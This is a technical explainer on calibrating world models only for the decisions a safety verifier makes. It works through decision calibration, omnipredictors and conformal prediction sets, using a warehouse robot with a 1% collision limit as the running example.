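# Calibrating a world model only for the decisions a verifier or controller makes

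## What a verifier needs from a world model

In AI safety, a world model is a model that gives a probability distribution over what happens after a proposed action or plan. Engineers write some by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, and train others on data, such as those for robots that plan from camera images. A verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check a plan against a safety specification before anyone carries the plan out. The specification states precisely which outcomes count as violations and how probable they are allowed to be. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several earlier proposals built on these three parts under the name "guaranteed safe AI".

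A world model can predict many things about a plan, such as where every object ends up, how long the work takes, and what the people nearby do. The verifier needs few of these predictions, mainly the probabilities of violation events (the events that the specification forbids). Making every prediction of a large model trustworthy is hard, and perhaps only the predictions behind the verifier's decisions need to be. Since about 2021, researchers have developed guarantees of this narrower kind. They include decision calibration, which requires prediction errors to average to zero within each group of cases that lead to the same decision, and omnipredictors, which are single predictors that serve many possible losses at once.

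### A plan, a collision and a 1% limit

Suppose a warehouse robot proposes a plan for carrying a package across the floor. The violation event is a collision, which either happens or doesn't in each run. The verifier takes the predicted probability of a collision from the world model and approves the plan if that probability is below 1%.

The 1% comes from the costs. Let a collision cost 100, let a refusal cost 1 (the package arrives late), and let an approved plan that runs without a collision cost nothing. If p is the probability of a collision, approving has an expected loss of 100p, and refusing has a loss of exactly 1. Approval is the cheaper action when

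100p < 1, that is, when p < 0.01.

The limit depends only on the ratio of the two costs. With a collision cost of 10,000, it would be 0.01%. This verifier plays the best response to the prediction, which is the action that would be optimal if the prediction were exactly right.

Gopalan and Hu (2025) derive a threshold the same way in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and going without it in the rain is a loss of 0.9, so carrying it is better when 0.1(1 − p) < 0.9p, or p > 0.1, where p is the probability of rain. In their example caution causes a loss only on dry days, whereas the robot's owner takes a loss on every refusal, including refusals of plans that would have ended in a collision. If only refusals of safe plans caused a loss, the robot's limit would move from 1/100 to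 1/101.

Rules of this form are common in the research literature. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an action when its probability of harm is too high, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes "probabilistic shields" that block actions on the same grounds. Some designs use a relative limit instead. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the proposed guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

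The verifier adds up the predicted probabilities of all the outcomes in which the robot collides with something, then checks whether the total is within the limit. A prediction error affects the decision only if it puts the total on the wrong side of that limit. For example, if the limit is 1%, a model that predicts 0.2% when the true probability is 0.7% has made a large relative error, but the verifier still accepts the plan, as it should. Predicting 0.9% when the true probability is 1.1% is a smaller relative error, but it leads the verifier to accept a plan it should have refused. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, calls an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant relation, such as whether a plan is admissible or which plan ranks as safest.

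### Calibration and full calibration

The verifier never sees the true probability of a collision for a single plan. It sees runs that end in a collision or don't. Calibration is a standard of correctness that one can test against such records: among all cases given the same prediction, the observed frequency should equal the predicted probability. If the model assigns a collision probability of 0.5% to 10,000 plans, about 50 of them should end in collisions. In symbols, for every value v that the model predicts,

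P(collision | prediction = v) = v.

This is enough to make the best response sensible. Among the plans predicted at 0.5%, approval has an average loss of 0.5 per plan and refusal has a loss of 1, which matches the verifier's calculation. A verifier that has only the prediction can't do better than to treat it as accurate.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the gap between each predicted value and the frequency observed at that value, averaged over the cases. It is zero for a calibrated model. Because predictions are real numbers, few cases share exactly the same one, so analysts sort them into bins to estimate the error. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that the result then depends on the number and width of the bins. When there are many possible outcomes, the common version of the metric also uses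 only the probability of the most likely one. For a delivery robot, the most likely outcome is hardly ever a collision, so a good score on that version is little evidence that the model's collision probabilities are calibrated.

Full calibration, also called distribution calibration, extends the condition to the entire predicted distribution. For every distribution q that the model predicts, the real outcomes of the cases that receive q must follow q. Full calibration implies calibration on collisions. Plans with a predicted collision probability of 0.5% may have different predicted distributions, but plans that share a distribution have a collision rate of 0.5%, so the overall rate is also 0.5%. The converse is false, because a model can have its collision probabilities right and get the travel time wrong on every run.

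The stronger condition, full calibration, requires more data. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) note that certifying it means examining the cases behind each distinct prediction, and that the number of distinct predictions can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. They introduced decision calibration to avoid the need for so much data.

### Calibrated and useless

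A calibrated model can be inaccurate. Suppose that 90% of the robot's plans cross a clear floor, with a true collision probability of 0.1%, and 10% cross a crowded one, with a true probability of 5%. The base rate over all plans is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. A model that ignores the plan and always predicts 0.59% is perfectly calibrated, because all plans get the same prediction and their overall collision rate is 0.59%. Simeone shows that a model that always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes is also fully calibrated.

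The constant forecast is also useless as a safety check. Because 0.59% is below the limit, the verifier approves every plan, including those for a crowded floor, at an average loss of 0.59 per plan. A model that predicts the two true probabilities lets the verifier approve the clear plans and refuse the crowded ones, which reduces the average loss to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. If crowded plans made up 30% of the total, the base rate would be 1.57%, and a constant forecast of that rate would make the verifier refuse every plan.

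The constant forecast meets a specification that limits the collision rate across all approved plans, since that rate is 0.59%. It breaks one that limits the collision probability of each plan, since a tenth of the approved plans exceed the limit fivefold. Calibration can only show whether the first kind of limit is met. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration likewise guarantees nothing about individual decisions. Gopalan and Hu give the medical example of a risk score that is calibrated for the general population but wrong for a small group of patients with a particular history.

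The average also depends on which cases it covers. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) imagines a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then identifies a rarely visited shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and none appeared in the training data. Because so few training runs use the shortcut, the error barely changes a calibration measure computed over the training data.

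### What guaranteed safe AI requires of the model

In some ways Dalrymple and colleagues require much less of a world model than full calibration. They write that it need not be "complete", and that the adequate level of detail depends on the safety specification and on where the AI system operates. It need not predict arbitrary properties of the world, and the predictions it does make need not be precise. A coarser model can be easier to verify, though its predictions may be less accurate. The robot's world model can omit the colour of the boxes, but it has to include the positions of people.

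They are stricter about the effects that do matter. Their definition requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to "conservatively overapproximate" them. The difficulty of doing this depends heavily on the specification. A collision is a fairly contained event. Their harder case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Harm can depend on all sorts of facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Nearly every prediction then becomes relevant, and calibrating only some of them may save little work.

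The formal version of their definition shows one form overapproximation can take. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of one or more probability distributions. They suggest using such sets for people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model lists what a person might do, and the verifier must check the specification against every entry. If the robot's plan has a collision probability of 0.2% when a worker stands still and 3% when the worker steps back into the aisle, the verifier uses the 3% and rejects the plan, without anyone having to estimate how often workers step back.

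On their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, level 9 is a sound upper bound, meaning the true probability of failure is at most the value the verifier establishes. Any such bound is relative to the world model, and they give a simple rule for how much model error weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in ten thousand and a plan of 100 steps, that comes to about 99%, so model error alone uses up the robot's whole 1% allowance.

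*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, still describes specifications as upper bounds on the probability of harm, measured against doing nothing. It drops the programme's earlier aim of building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper", because international agreement on this has become less likely.

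### Never understating risk, and being right on average

A model overapproximates risk if it never understates it. A model is calibrated if it is right on average among cases with the same prediction, so it can still understate some risks and overstate others. A model can have either property without the other. The table compares five models on the mix of 90% clear and 10% crowded plans.

| Model | Prediction, clear floor | Prediction, crowded floor | Verdicts | Expected calibration error (percentage points) | Average loss |
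|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.1% | 5% | approve, refuse | 0 | 0.19 |
| Base rate only | 0.59% | 0.59% | approve, approve | 0 | 0.59 |
| Overconfident | 0.1% | 0.5% | approve, approve | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Mildly cautious | 0.5% | 8% | approve, refuse | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Very cautious | 2% | 20% | refuse, refuse | 3.21 | 1.00 |

The mildly cautious model has a larger calibration error than the overconfident one but leads to the right decisions. The base-rate model has no calibration error but understates the risk of every crowded plan. A low calibration error across all predictions is therefore a poor guide to whether this verifier will make the right decisions. The very cautious model never understates a risk, but it also keeps the robot from ever moving.

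Researchers build overapproximations in several ways. Bengio and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory of the world. The highest harm estimate on the committee is always a safe upper bound, while the average can be too low if the other experts underestimate the harm. Their method makes the highest estimate less conservative by weighting each theory by its plausibility given the data. The resulting bound holds once there is enough data, provided the true theory had some prior weight. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) widens estimated intervals for how often a perception system detects an object, so that with high confidence they contain the true rates. This guarantee assumes that the widening is at least as large as the real variation among the situations grouped together.

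In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied filters that accept or refuse a robot's proposed actions based on a world model's compressed internal state, and measured how many safe actions they refuse. If a safe and an unsafe action look alike in that state, a filter that refuses the unsafe one must also refuse the safe one. They sorted logged actions into cells of similar cases and considered filters that give one verdict per cell. They proved that if such a filter accepts no logged unsafe action, it must refuse at least the fraction of safe actions that are in a cell with an unsafe one. In a visual navigation task, they compared three designs under the same guarantee against accepting unsafe actions. The design with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach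 the most goals. Filters with the same safety guarantee can therefore differ in usefulness, depending on how well the model distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones.

Their paper also uses "calibration" in another sense. In "conformal calibration", the engineer uses held-out unsafe examples to set the filter's threshold, which limits the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts. Calibrated probabilities instead describe the share of accepted actions that turn out to be unsafe.

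### Two questions and three kinds of evidence

Calibrating a world model only on the events that the verifier checks may be enough for some aims but not others. The aim could be the lowest loss that the predictions allow, a collision rate under 1% across approved plans, or a collision probability under 1% for each approved plan. This narrower calibration may also need less data, less computation and less work to confirm than full calibration, because there is far less to calibrate for one event than for a whole distribution. However, collisions are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes many runs.

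Theorems can establish whether a guarantee follows from stated assumptions and how much data the guarantee requires in the worst case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but a proof can't show that a particular robot's world model meets those assumptions.

Controlled experiments on predictors and learned models can show whether a recalibration method works with realistic amounts of data, and whether better-calibrated predictions lead to better decisions on held-out cases. They usually don't let those decisions affect what happens next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that improved calibration "supports but does not prove safer planning".

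Tests on simulated or physical control systems come closest to measuring the outcome of interest, because they show whether the robot collides. Their results hold for the scenarios, controller and running time that the experimenters chose, and a run without collisions doesn't show that the model represents every hazard. It also doesn't show that calibration prevented collisions, unless the experimenters compared runs that differed only in calibration.

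## Proofs for a decision fixed in advance

Theorems are easiest to prove about a verifier with one violation event and known costs. These give it one known limit, like the 1% limit for the warehouse robot.

### From a world model to one number

For each plan, the world model predicts a distribution q over runs, where a run is a full account of what happens after the robot sets off. The violation event V is the set of runs that contain a collision, and the verifier's one number is

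r(q) = the sum of q(y) over all runs y in V.

If the model is fully calibrated, this event probability is calibrated too, because the collision rate among all plans with r(q) = v is a weighted average of rates that each equal v.

Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) prove a general version of this step in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*. They show that calibration carries over to any coarser quantity computed from the prediction. The result also covers approximate calibration, because merging groups of cases averages their errors and so can't increase the largest one. But the bound applies to each outcome separately. If a collision can happen in 1,000 distinct runs, and the frequency of each is off by up to 0.001 percentage points, the errors could add up to a full percentage point, which is the robot's entire limit. Calibrating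 the event probability directly avoids this build-up.

The converse fails even if the model gets every travel time right. Suppose it predicts different travel times for fast and slow plans but gives both a collision probability of 0.5%. If the two kinds are equally common, and fast plans collide 0.9% of the time and slow ones 0.1%, then the event probability is calibrated but the full distribution isn't, because plans given the "fast" distribution collide more often than it predicts. With a collision limit of 1%, the verifier still correctly approves both kinds.

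### Decision calibration

Even calibrating this one number may be more than the verifier needs, since it only compares the number with a limit. Zhao and colleagues define decision calibration for a chosen family of loss functions. A loss function ℓ(y, a) gives the cost of action a when the outcome is y. Each loss has a best-response rule, which picks the cheapest action for every predicted distribution. A model is decision calibrated for the family if, for every loss ℓ and every best-response rule δ in it,

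average of ℓ(ŷ, δ(q)) = average of ℓ(y, δ(q)),

where ŷ is an outcome drawn at random from the prediction q, and y is the real outcome. The left side is a simulated loss. The decision maker can compute it from the predictions alone, before any plan runs.

Two guarantees follow. The first is accurate loss estimation, meaning that a decision maker who best-responds knows in advance the average loss of their decisions. Zhao and colleagues point out that this helps when outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up on all its patients. The second is no regret, meaning that no other rule in the family would have had a lower true loss. To prove this, note that the best response has the lowest simulated loss because it picks the action with the lowest expected loss for each prediction. Simulated and true losses agree for every rule in the family, so the best response also has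 the lowest true loss.

Derr and colleagues object that the definition tests each loss under rules that belong to other losses, and they found no convincing reason for that. Their own definition tests each loss only under its own best response. This still gives accurate loss estimates, but the no-regret proof needs the pairs that match a loss with another loss's rule. The robot's verifier shows why. A refusal has a loss of 1 whatever would have happened, so the simulated and true losses of refusals always agree. A model could therefore assign a 5% collision probability to plans that never collide and still pass Derr and colleagues' test for this one loss, while the verifier kept refusing safe plans.

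Zhao and colleagues also show that several older kinds of calibration are decision calibration for particular families of losses. In each row of the table, a model meets the older requirement if and only if it is decision calibrated for the decisions on the right.

| Kind of calibration | Requirement | Decisions it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | The most likely class is correct as often as its predicted probability | Name a class, or answer "I don't know" at a fixed cost |
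| Classwise calibration | The predicted probability of each class matches its frequency | Say yes or no to one class, or abstain, at any costs |
| Full calibration | The entire predicted distribution matches the observed frequencies | Any decision with any number of actions |

Confidence calibration, which the common version of the expected calibration error measures, therefore doesn't cover the verifier's decision.

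For a yes-or-no event, Derr and colleagues prove a sharper equivalence, using their matched definition and assuming that the model predicts finitely many values. They consider losses in which a false alarm has loss t and a miss has loss 1 − t, so the limit is t. A model's event probability is calibrated if and only if the model is decision calibrated for these losses at every t from 0 to 1. Someone who might use any limit therefore needs ordinary calibration of the collision probability, but the robot's verifier uses only one limit.

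### Two averages instead of a curve

For one known decision, the requirement comes down to one condition per action. The decision region of an action is the set of predictions to which that action is the best response. For the robot, the region for approval is every probability below 1%, and the region for refusal is everything above. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, use a slightly stronger form of decision calibration, in which prediction errors must average to zero within each region. With p as the predicted probability, and "collision" equal to 1 if one happens and 0 otherwise, the conditions are:

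average of (collision − p) over approved plans = 0,

average of (collision − p) over refused plans = 0.

These conditions rule out swap regret, which is the most a decision maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, for instance by refusing everything it approved. At every prediction in the region of an action a, the expected loss of a is no higher than that of any other action b. Expected loss is a weighted sum of outcome probabilities, so the same comparison holds at the region's average prediction, which by assumption equals the observed frequency. The average loss of a on the real outcomes in that region is therefore no higher than that of b, and replacing a with b gains nothing.

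In the robot's case, every approved plan has a predicted collision probability below 1%, so the average prediction for these plans is also below 1%. Their collision rate equals that average, so the average loss from approving them is less than 1 per plan. The same argument proves that the approved plans meet a specification that limits their overall collision rate to 1%.

Suppose the model evaluates 10,000 plans and uses only three predicted values.

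| Predicted probability | Plans | Collisions predicted | Collisions observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4,000 | 8 | 32 | 0.8% |
| 0.8% | 4,000 | 32 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5% |

The model swaps the two lower values. Its expected calibration error is 0.48 percentage points, slightly worse than that of the overconfident model in the earlier table, which led the verifier to approve every crowded plan. But at a limit of 1%, the swap does no harm. The verifier approves the first 8,000 plans, for which the model predicts 40 collisions and 40 occur. It refuses the other 2,000, for which the predicted and actual collision counts also match. The predicted and true losses are both (40 × 100 + 2,000 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.6 per plan.

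If the cost of a collision rises to 200, the limit moves to 0.5%, and the verifier approves only the 4,000 plans with a predicted risk of 0.2%. The model predicts 8 collisions among them, but 32 occur. The owner expects an average loss of 0.76 per plan but incurs 1.24, which is more than the loss of 1 from refusing every plan. The errors that cancelled at the old limit no longer do, because the new limit separates the plans whose risk was underestimated from those whose risk was overestimated. Decision calibration for one limit therefore gives no guarantee at other limits.

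A correct overall average isn't enough either. Suppose the predictions and the original 1% limit stay the same, and 140 collisions occur, as predicted, but 120 of them are among the 8,000 approved plans. The collision rate there is 1.5%, so the average loss from an approval is 1.5, when a refusal would have meant a loss of 1. The loss over all plans averages 1.4 per plan instead of the predicted 0.6. The model underestimates collisions among the approved plans and overestimates them by the same number among the refused ones, so a test on the total can't detect the errors.

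Derr and colleagues discuss a real system with errors of this sort. Schools in Wisconsin used a model to predict each pupil's chance of graduating on time, and officials sorted pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. Within these categories, the average prediction didn't match the graduation rate. The high-risk group did have the lowest graduation rate, so officials could tell which pupils most needed help, but they couldn't rely on the predictions to estimate how many in each group would drop out.

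### A smaller model with full calibration

Zhao and colleagues use region averages to connect decision calibration with full calibration. They start with a model that is decision calibrated for all losses with K actions, and fix one of those losses. They then replace each prediction with the average of the predictions in its decision region. The new model has at most K different predictions, one for each action, and has two useful properties.

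The new model is fully calibrated, because the cases that share a new prediction are exactly the cases in one region, and the average prediction in each region already matched the average outcome. It also leads to the same actions, because an action that has the lowest expected loss at every prediction in a region also has the lowest expected loss at their average. In the example with 10,000 plans and a 1% limit, the new model predicts 0.5% for the 8,000 approved plans and 5% for the rest. Both figures are correct, and every plan gets the same verdict as before.

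They conclude that with a limited number of actions, decision calibration is "actually as strong as distribution calibration". That is true if the comparison is with this coarse model, which keeps one number per action, but fully calibrating the original, finer predictions could still lead to better decisions.

### The recalibration algorithm

An algorithm by the same authors turns any existing predictor into one that is approximately decision calibrated for every loss with K actions. It runs in rounds of three steps each.

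1. Search for the division of the predictions into K decision regions that has the largest total error, adding up the size of the average error in each region weighted by the region's share of the cases.
2. Compute the average error within each of those regions.
3. Add that average to every prediction in the region, and adjust the results if necessary so that they are still valid probabilities.

The algorithm stops when the largest total error is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

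The verifier's loss is known, so an engineer can skip the search and correct the two regions directly. One round may not be enough, though, because a correction can push some predictions across the limit. Suppose the model again predicts 0.2% for 4,000 plans, 0.8% for another 4,000 and 5% for 2,000, but the three groups have 20, 80 and 100 collisions. The 8,000 approved plans have 60 more collisions than predicted, a gap of 0.75 percentage points, so the first round raises their predictions to 0.95% and 1.55%. This puts the second group above the limit and into the refused region. The second round lowers the prediction for the plans still approved to 0.5% and raises the predictions for the refused plans to 1.85% and 5.3%. The average prediction in each region now matches its collision rate, and the verifier's loss has fallen from 1.2 to 0.8 per plan.

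The proof that the process ends uses the squared error, which is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome, averaged over cases. Shifting a region's predictions by their average error d reduces the squared error in that region by at least d². If the total error over K regions is still above ε, the combined reduction in that round is at least ε²/K. The squared error can't start above 2 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 2K/ε² rounds. Zhao and colleagues write this bound as O(K/ε²), which leaves out the constant factor. This is a worst case, and about five rounds were enough in their experiment on images of skin lesions.

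The argument also shows that recalibration doesn't make the predictions less accurate. Without this guarantee, an algorithm could discard information and always forecast the base rate, which is also decision calibrated. With a finite sample, the squared error can rise slightly, but enough data makes the increase as small as one likes.

When the losses are unknown, the search in the first step is the hard part, because a small change in a boundary can abruptly move cases from one region to another. Zhao and colleagues make the boundaries gradual, so that each prediction belongs partly to several regions and the search can use gradient descent. Predictions that pass the test with gradual boundaries also pass the original test.

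### When a region's average hides a bad prediction

Relying on region averages can miss plans that the verifier should refuse. Suppose the verifier approves 2,000 plans with a predicted collision probability of 0.2% and 6,000 with one of 0.6%. The model predicts 4 + 36 = 40 collisions, and 40 occur, so the region passes the test. But 30 of the collisions happen in the first group and only 10 in the second. The plans that look safest therefore have a collision rate of 1.5%, and refusing them would reduce the loss on those plans from 3,000 to 2,000.

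The no-swap-regret guarantee still holds here, since refusing all 8,000 plans would be worse than approving them, but it is weak. As Kiyani and colleagues point out, it compares the best response only with rules that treat every approved plan alike. A rule that uses the predictions themselves can do better. Full calibration would exclude this case because it requires each predicted value to be right.

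Kiyani and colleagues answer with a theorem about how a verifier should act when the model is known to be decision calibrated and nothing else is known about its errors. Each predicted value could then correspond to many different real collision rates, as long as the average real rate in each decision region matches the average prediction there. The robust rule, also called minimax optimal, is the one with the lowest worst-case loss across all the sets of real rates that meet this condition. The theorem shows that this rule is the best response, which means the verifier should act as if the predictions were exactly right.

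The best response takes the same action throughout a region, so its loss depends only on the region's average collision rate. Calibration fixes that average, so the best response has the same loss in every possible truth. In one possible truth, all the predictions are exactly right, and no rule has a lower loss than the best response. Every other rule's worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as the best response's.

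In the example, the best response has a loss of 4,000 on the 8,000 plans, whichever possible truth holds. The table compares it with a rule that refuses the plans at 0.2% and approves those at 0.6%.

| Possible truth | Collisions at 0.2% | Collisions at 0.6% | Loss of best response | Loss of the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case in the objection | 30 | 10 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Predictions exactly right | 4 | 36 | 4,000 | 5,600 |
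| Worst case for the other rule | 0 | 40 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The objection still holds despite the theorem. The other rule is better in the first row, and an engineer with the records would see 30 collisions where the model predicted 4. That engineer knows more than the theorem assumes and should correct the predictions at 0.2%. The theorem is more useful when a model gives nearly every plan its own prediction. The records then contain too few cases at any one predicted value to reveal such an error, but they may contain enough to check an average over thousands of approved plans.

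### How much calibration is enough

Kiyani and colleagues describe calibration guarantees by their test functions. A test function weights each case according to its prediction, and a model passes the test if its weighted errors average to zero. They found that as a model passes more tests, the robust rule becomes less cautious in a sharp transition rather than gradually. The example of 10,000 plans with 140 predicted collisions can illustrate this.

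With no tests, the true collision probability of every plan could be 100%, so the robust rule refuses them all. If the predictions are known only to be right on average overall, the robust rule treats every plan as having the average probability of 1.4% and again refuses them all, at a loss of 1 per plan. Once the predictions are also right on average on each side of the 1% limit, the robust rule is to follow them, and the guaranteed loss falls to 0.6. Adding more tests, up to full calibration, changes neither the rule nor the guaranteed loss. For a decision with m actions, m tests are enough.

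The tests have to match the decision. Engineers often sort predictions into bins and correct the average in each one. Suppose one bin runs from 0.6% to 6% and contains the 4,000 plans at 0.8% and the 2,000 at 5%. Their average prediction is 2.2%. If a verifier can rely only on this average, it should refuse all 6,000 plans, even though 4,000 of them have predictions below the 1% limit. If the engineer puts a bin edge at 1%, following the predictions is robust again. Kiyani and colleagues prove that when several verifiers share a model, following its predictions is the robust rule for each of them if the model passes the tests for all of their decisions. For verifiers with limits of 0.5% and 1%, the predictions have to be right on average above and below each limit.

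The theorem also has a version for averages that match only approximately, as real ones do. Suppose the predicted and actual numbers of collisions in each region differ by at most a fraction ε of all plans. Following the predictions then gives a worst-case loss within mLε of the best possible, where L is the largest rate at which any action's expected loss changes with the collision probability. For the robot, m = 2 and L = 100. If each region could be off by five collisions per 10,000 plans, then ε = 0.0005 and the gap is at most 0.1 per plan. If a collision instead caused a loss of 10,000, the same ε would allow a gap of 10, which is ten times the loss from refusing every plan. A larger collision loss therefore requires a proportionally smaller ε to keep the same bound, although the number of conditions stays at two.

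### What the proofs assume

The no-swap-regret result and the minimax theorem both concern averages, so, like calibration itself, they guarantee nothing about any individual plan. In the example of 8,000 approved plans with 40 collisions, each plan could have had a 0.5% chance of a collision, or 40 could have been certain to crash and the other 7,960 perfectly safe.

The theorems also compare only decision rules whose sole input is the prediction. A verifier that can detect a crowded floor might do better by using that fact directly. Zhao and colleagues note that covering such rules requires multicalibration, meaning calibration within every group in a chosen family.

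The proofs also assume a risk-neutral decision maker, one that cares only about average loss, when they replace the predictions in a region with their average. If a collision has a fixed loss, expected loss is linear in the collision probability. If the loss is nonlinear in what the model predicts, such as impact speed, one can describe the outcome by features in which the loss is linear. Tang, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, show that the data needed even to check decision calibration then grows with the number of features, unless the decision maker switches gradually between actions instead of at a sharp boundary.

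Kiyani and colleagues assume finitely many actions, which covers a verifier that approves or refuses but not a controller that chooses a steering angle from a continuous range. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) extends the minimax result to model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans ahead using a forecast. In that setting, treating the forecast as exact is robust if the calibration tests include, or can be combined into, a test that weights forecast errors by how much they change the value of the controller's chosen actions.

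### Prediction sets for risk-averse users

Some owners may care less about the average loss than about a limit that the robot's loss will stay within on, say, 99% of runs. Calibrated probabilities and the best response aren't the natural tools for these owners. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study users who maximise value at risk, the highest utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the share of failures that the user tolerates.

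They prove that such a user needs only a prediction set, which is a set of outcomes that contains the real one with probability at least 1 − α. The user should then follow the max-min rule and take the action with the best worst case in the set. Simeone gives a short proof that this rule is safe. Whenever the real outcome is in the set, which happens with probability at least 1 − α, the action does at least as well as its worst case there. With a well-chosen set, the rule also reaches the highest possible value at risk. The February 2025 paper includes an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, that builds such sets from any predictive model and a finite sample. The safety guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model leads to more cautious actions.

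For the robot, let α be 1%. If a plan has a true collision probability of 0.5%, the set can leave out "collision" and still contain the real outcome 99.5% of the time. The worst outcome in the set is then a safe delivery, so the verifier approves. If the probability is 5%, the set must include "collision", and the verifier refuses. The limit is again 1%, but it now comes from α instead of the costs. If a collision cost 10,000, a risk-neutral verifier would lower its limit to 0.01%, while this "risk-averse" verifier would still approve a plan with a 0.5% chance of collision, making it the less cautious of the two.

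Simeone explains that this happens because value at risk limits how often failures happen but does not account for how severe they are. He describes an alternative, conditional value at risk, which is the average utility over the worst α share of cases. For a plan with a 0.5% collision probability, half of the worst 1% of cases are collisions. With the original loss of 100 per collision, approval has an average loss of 50 over those cases, compared with 1 for refusal. Approval is better on this measure only if the collision probability is below 0.01%.

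The usual way of building prediction sets also brings back the problem of averages, because their coverage holds over all plans together and not for each plan. With 10,000 plans and an α of 1%, the real outcome may fall outside its set 100 times. Suppose the true collision probabilities are 0.5% for 8,000 plans and 5% for the other 2,000. Approving the first group would account for 40 of the 100 allowed failures. The verifier could also approve 1,200 of the plans with a 5% chance of collision, which would account for the other 60, and the guarantee would still hold. Coverage for each separate plan would prevent this, but guaranteeing it requires knowing the true distribution of outcomes for each plan. According to the paper on the algorithm, this distribution is unknown in practice and often can't be recovered from a finite sample.

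## Proofs for losses and thresholds not known in advance

A regulator could lower the robot's 1% limit to 0.5%, or the limit could rise because late deliveries become more expensive in a busy season. Decision calibration at the old limit guarantees nothing at the new one. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a market price as an example of a number that a loss may depend on and that engineers don't know when they train the model.

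Calibrating the collision probability itself covers every limit, but a forecast that always gives the base rate is also calibrated. The operator wants good decisions at whatever limit applies, and judging whether they are good requires a standard of comparison.

### One predictor for many losses

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) supplied such a standard in *Omnipredictors*. Their definition has three parts. The loss class contains the losses that might apply later, such as every combination of refusal and collision costs. The benchmark class contains decision rules to compete with, such as "refuse any plan that crosses a crowded floor". The post-processing map turns a prediction into an action once the loss is known, without any further data. For the verifier, this map is the comparison with the new limit. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in the loss class and every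 rule c in the benchmark class,

average of ℓ(y, k(p(x))) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + ε,

where x is the plan, y is the outcome, k is the post-processing map for ℓ, and ε is a small tolerance. The hardest rule to beat can change with the loss, but the predictor stays the same.

A single decision rule can't work for every threshold. Suppose the collision probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ measures how crowded an aisle is and x₂ how wide it is. The verifier should refuse a plan when x₁ > x₂ if the limit is 50%, and when 9x₁ > x₂ if the limit is 10%. Both boundaries are straight lines, but their slopes differ, so a score fitted to one limit ranks plans in the wrong order for the other. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues use this formula as an example and point out that the standard ways of recalibrating a score don't fix the problem.

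The true probabilities are an omnipredictor for every loss and every benchmark class, because the best response to them is the best possible action. In general nobody can learn them from samples, so researchers look for weaker properties that are enough to make a predictor an omnipredictor.

### The proof from multicalibration

The first such property was multicalibration, or calibration within every group in a chosen family. The 2021 proof uses a version based on correlation, which requires that among plans with the same prediction, the action a benchmark rule chooses is uncorrelated with whether the plan collides. For example, if the rule chooses a speed, that speed must be uncorrelated with collisions among all plans with prediction p.

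1. Separate the plans that collide from those that don't, and replace the rule's actions in each part with their average. If the loss is convex in the action, this can't increase the average loss.
2. Because the actions are uncorrelated with collisions, the two averages are nearly equal. Replace both with one action. If the loss changes at a limited rate as the action changes, this adds little.
3. The rule now takes the same action on every plan with prediction p. These plans collide at rate p, so the best single action is the best response to p.

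The best response therefore does nearly as well as any benchmark rule, for every convex loss of this kind. If the covariance between actions and collisions is at most α on average, and B is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the action, the best response's loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most 2αB. For a verifier that can approve, refuse or choose at random between the two, B is 99, since refusing a plan that would have collided reduces the loss from 100 to 1. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 per plan then requires an α of about 0.0005.

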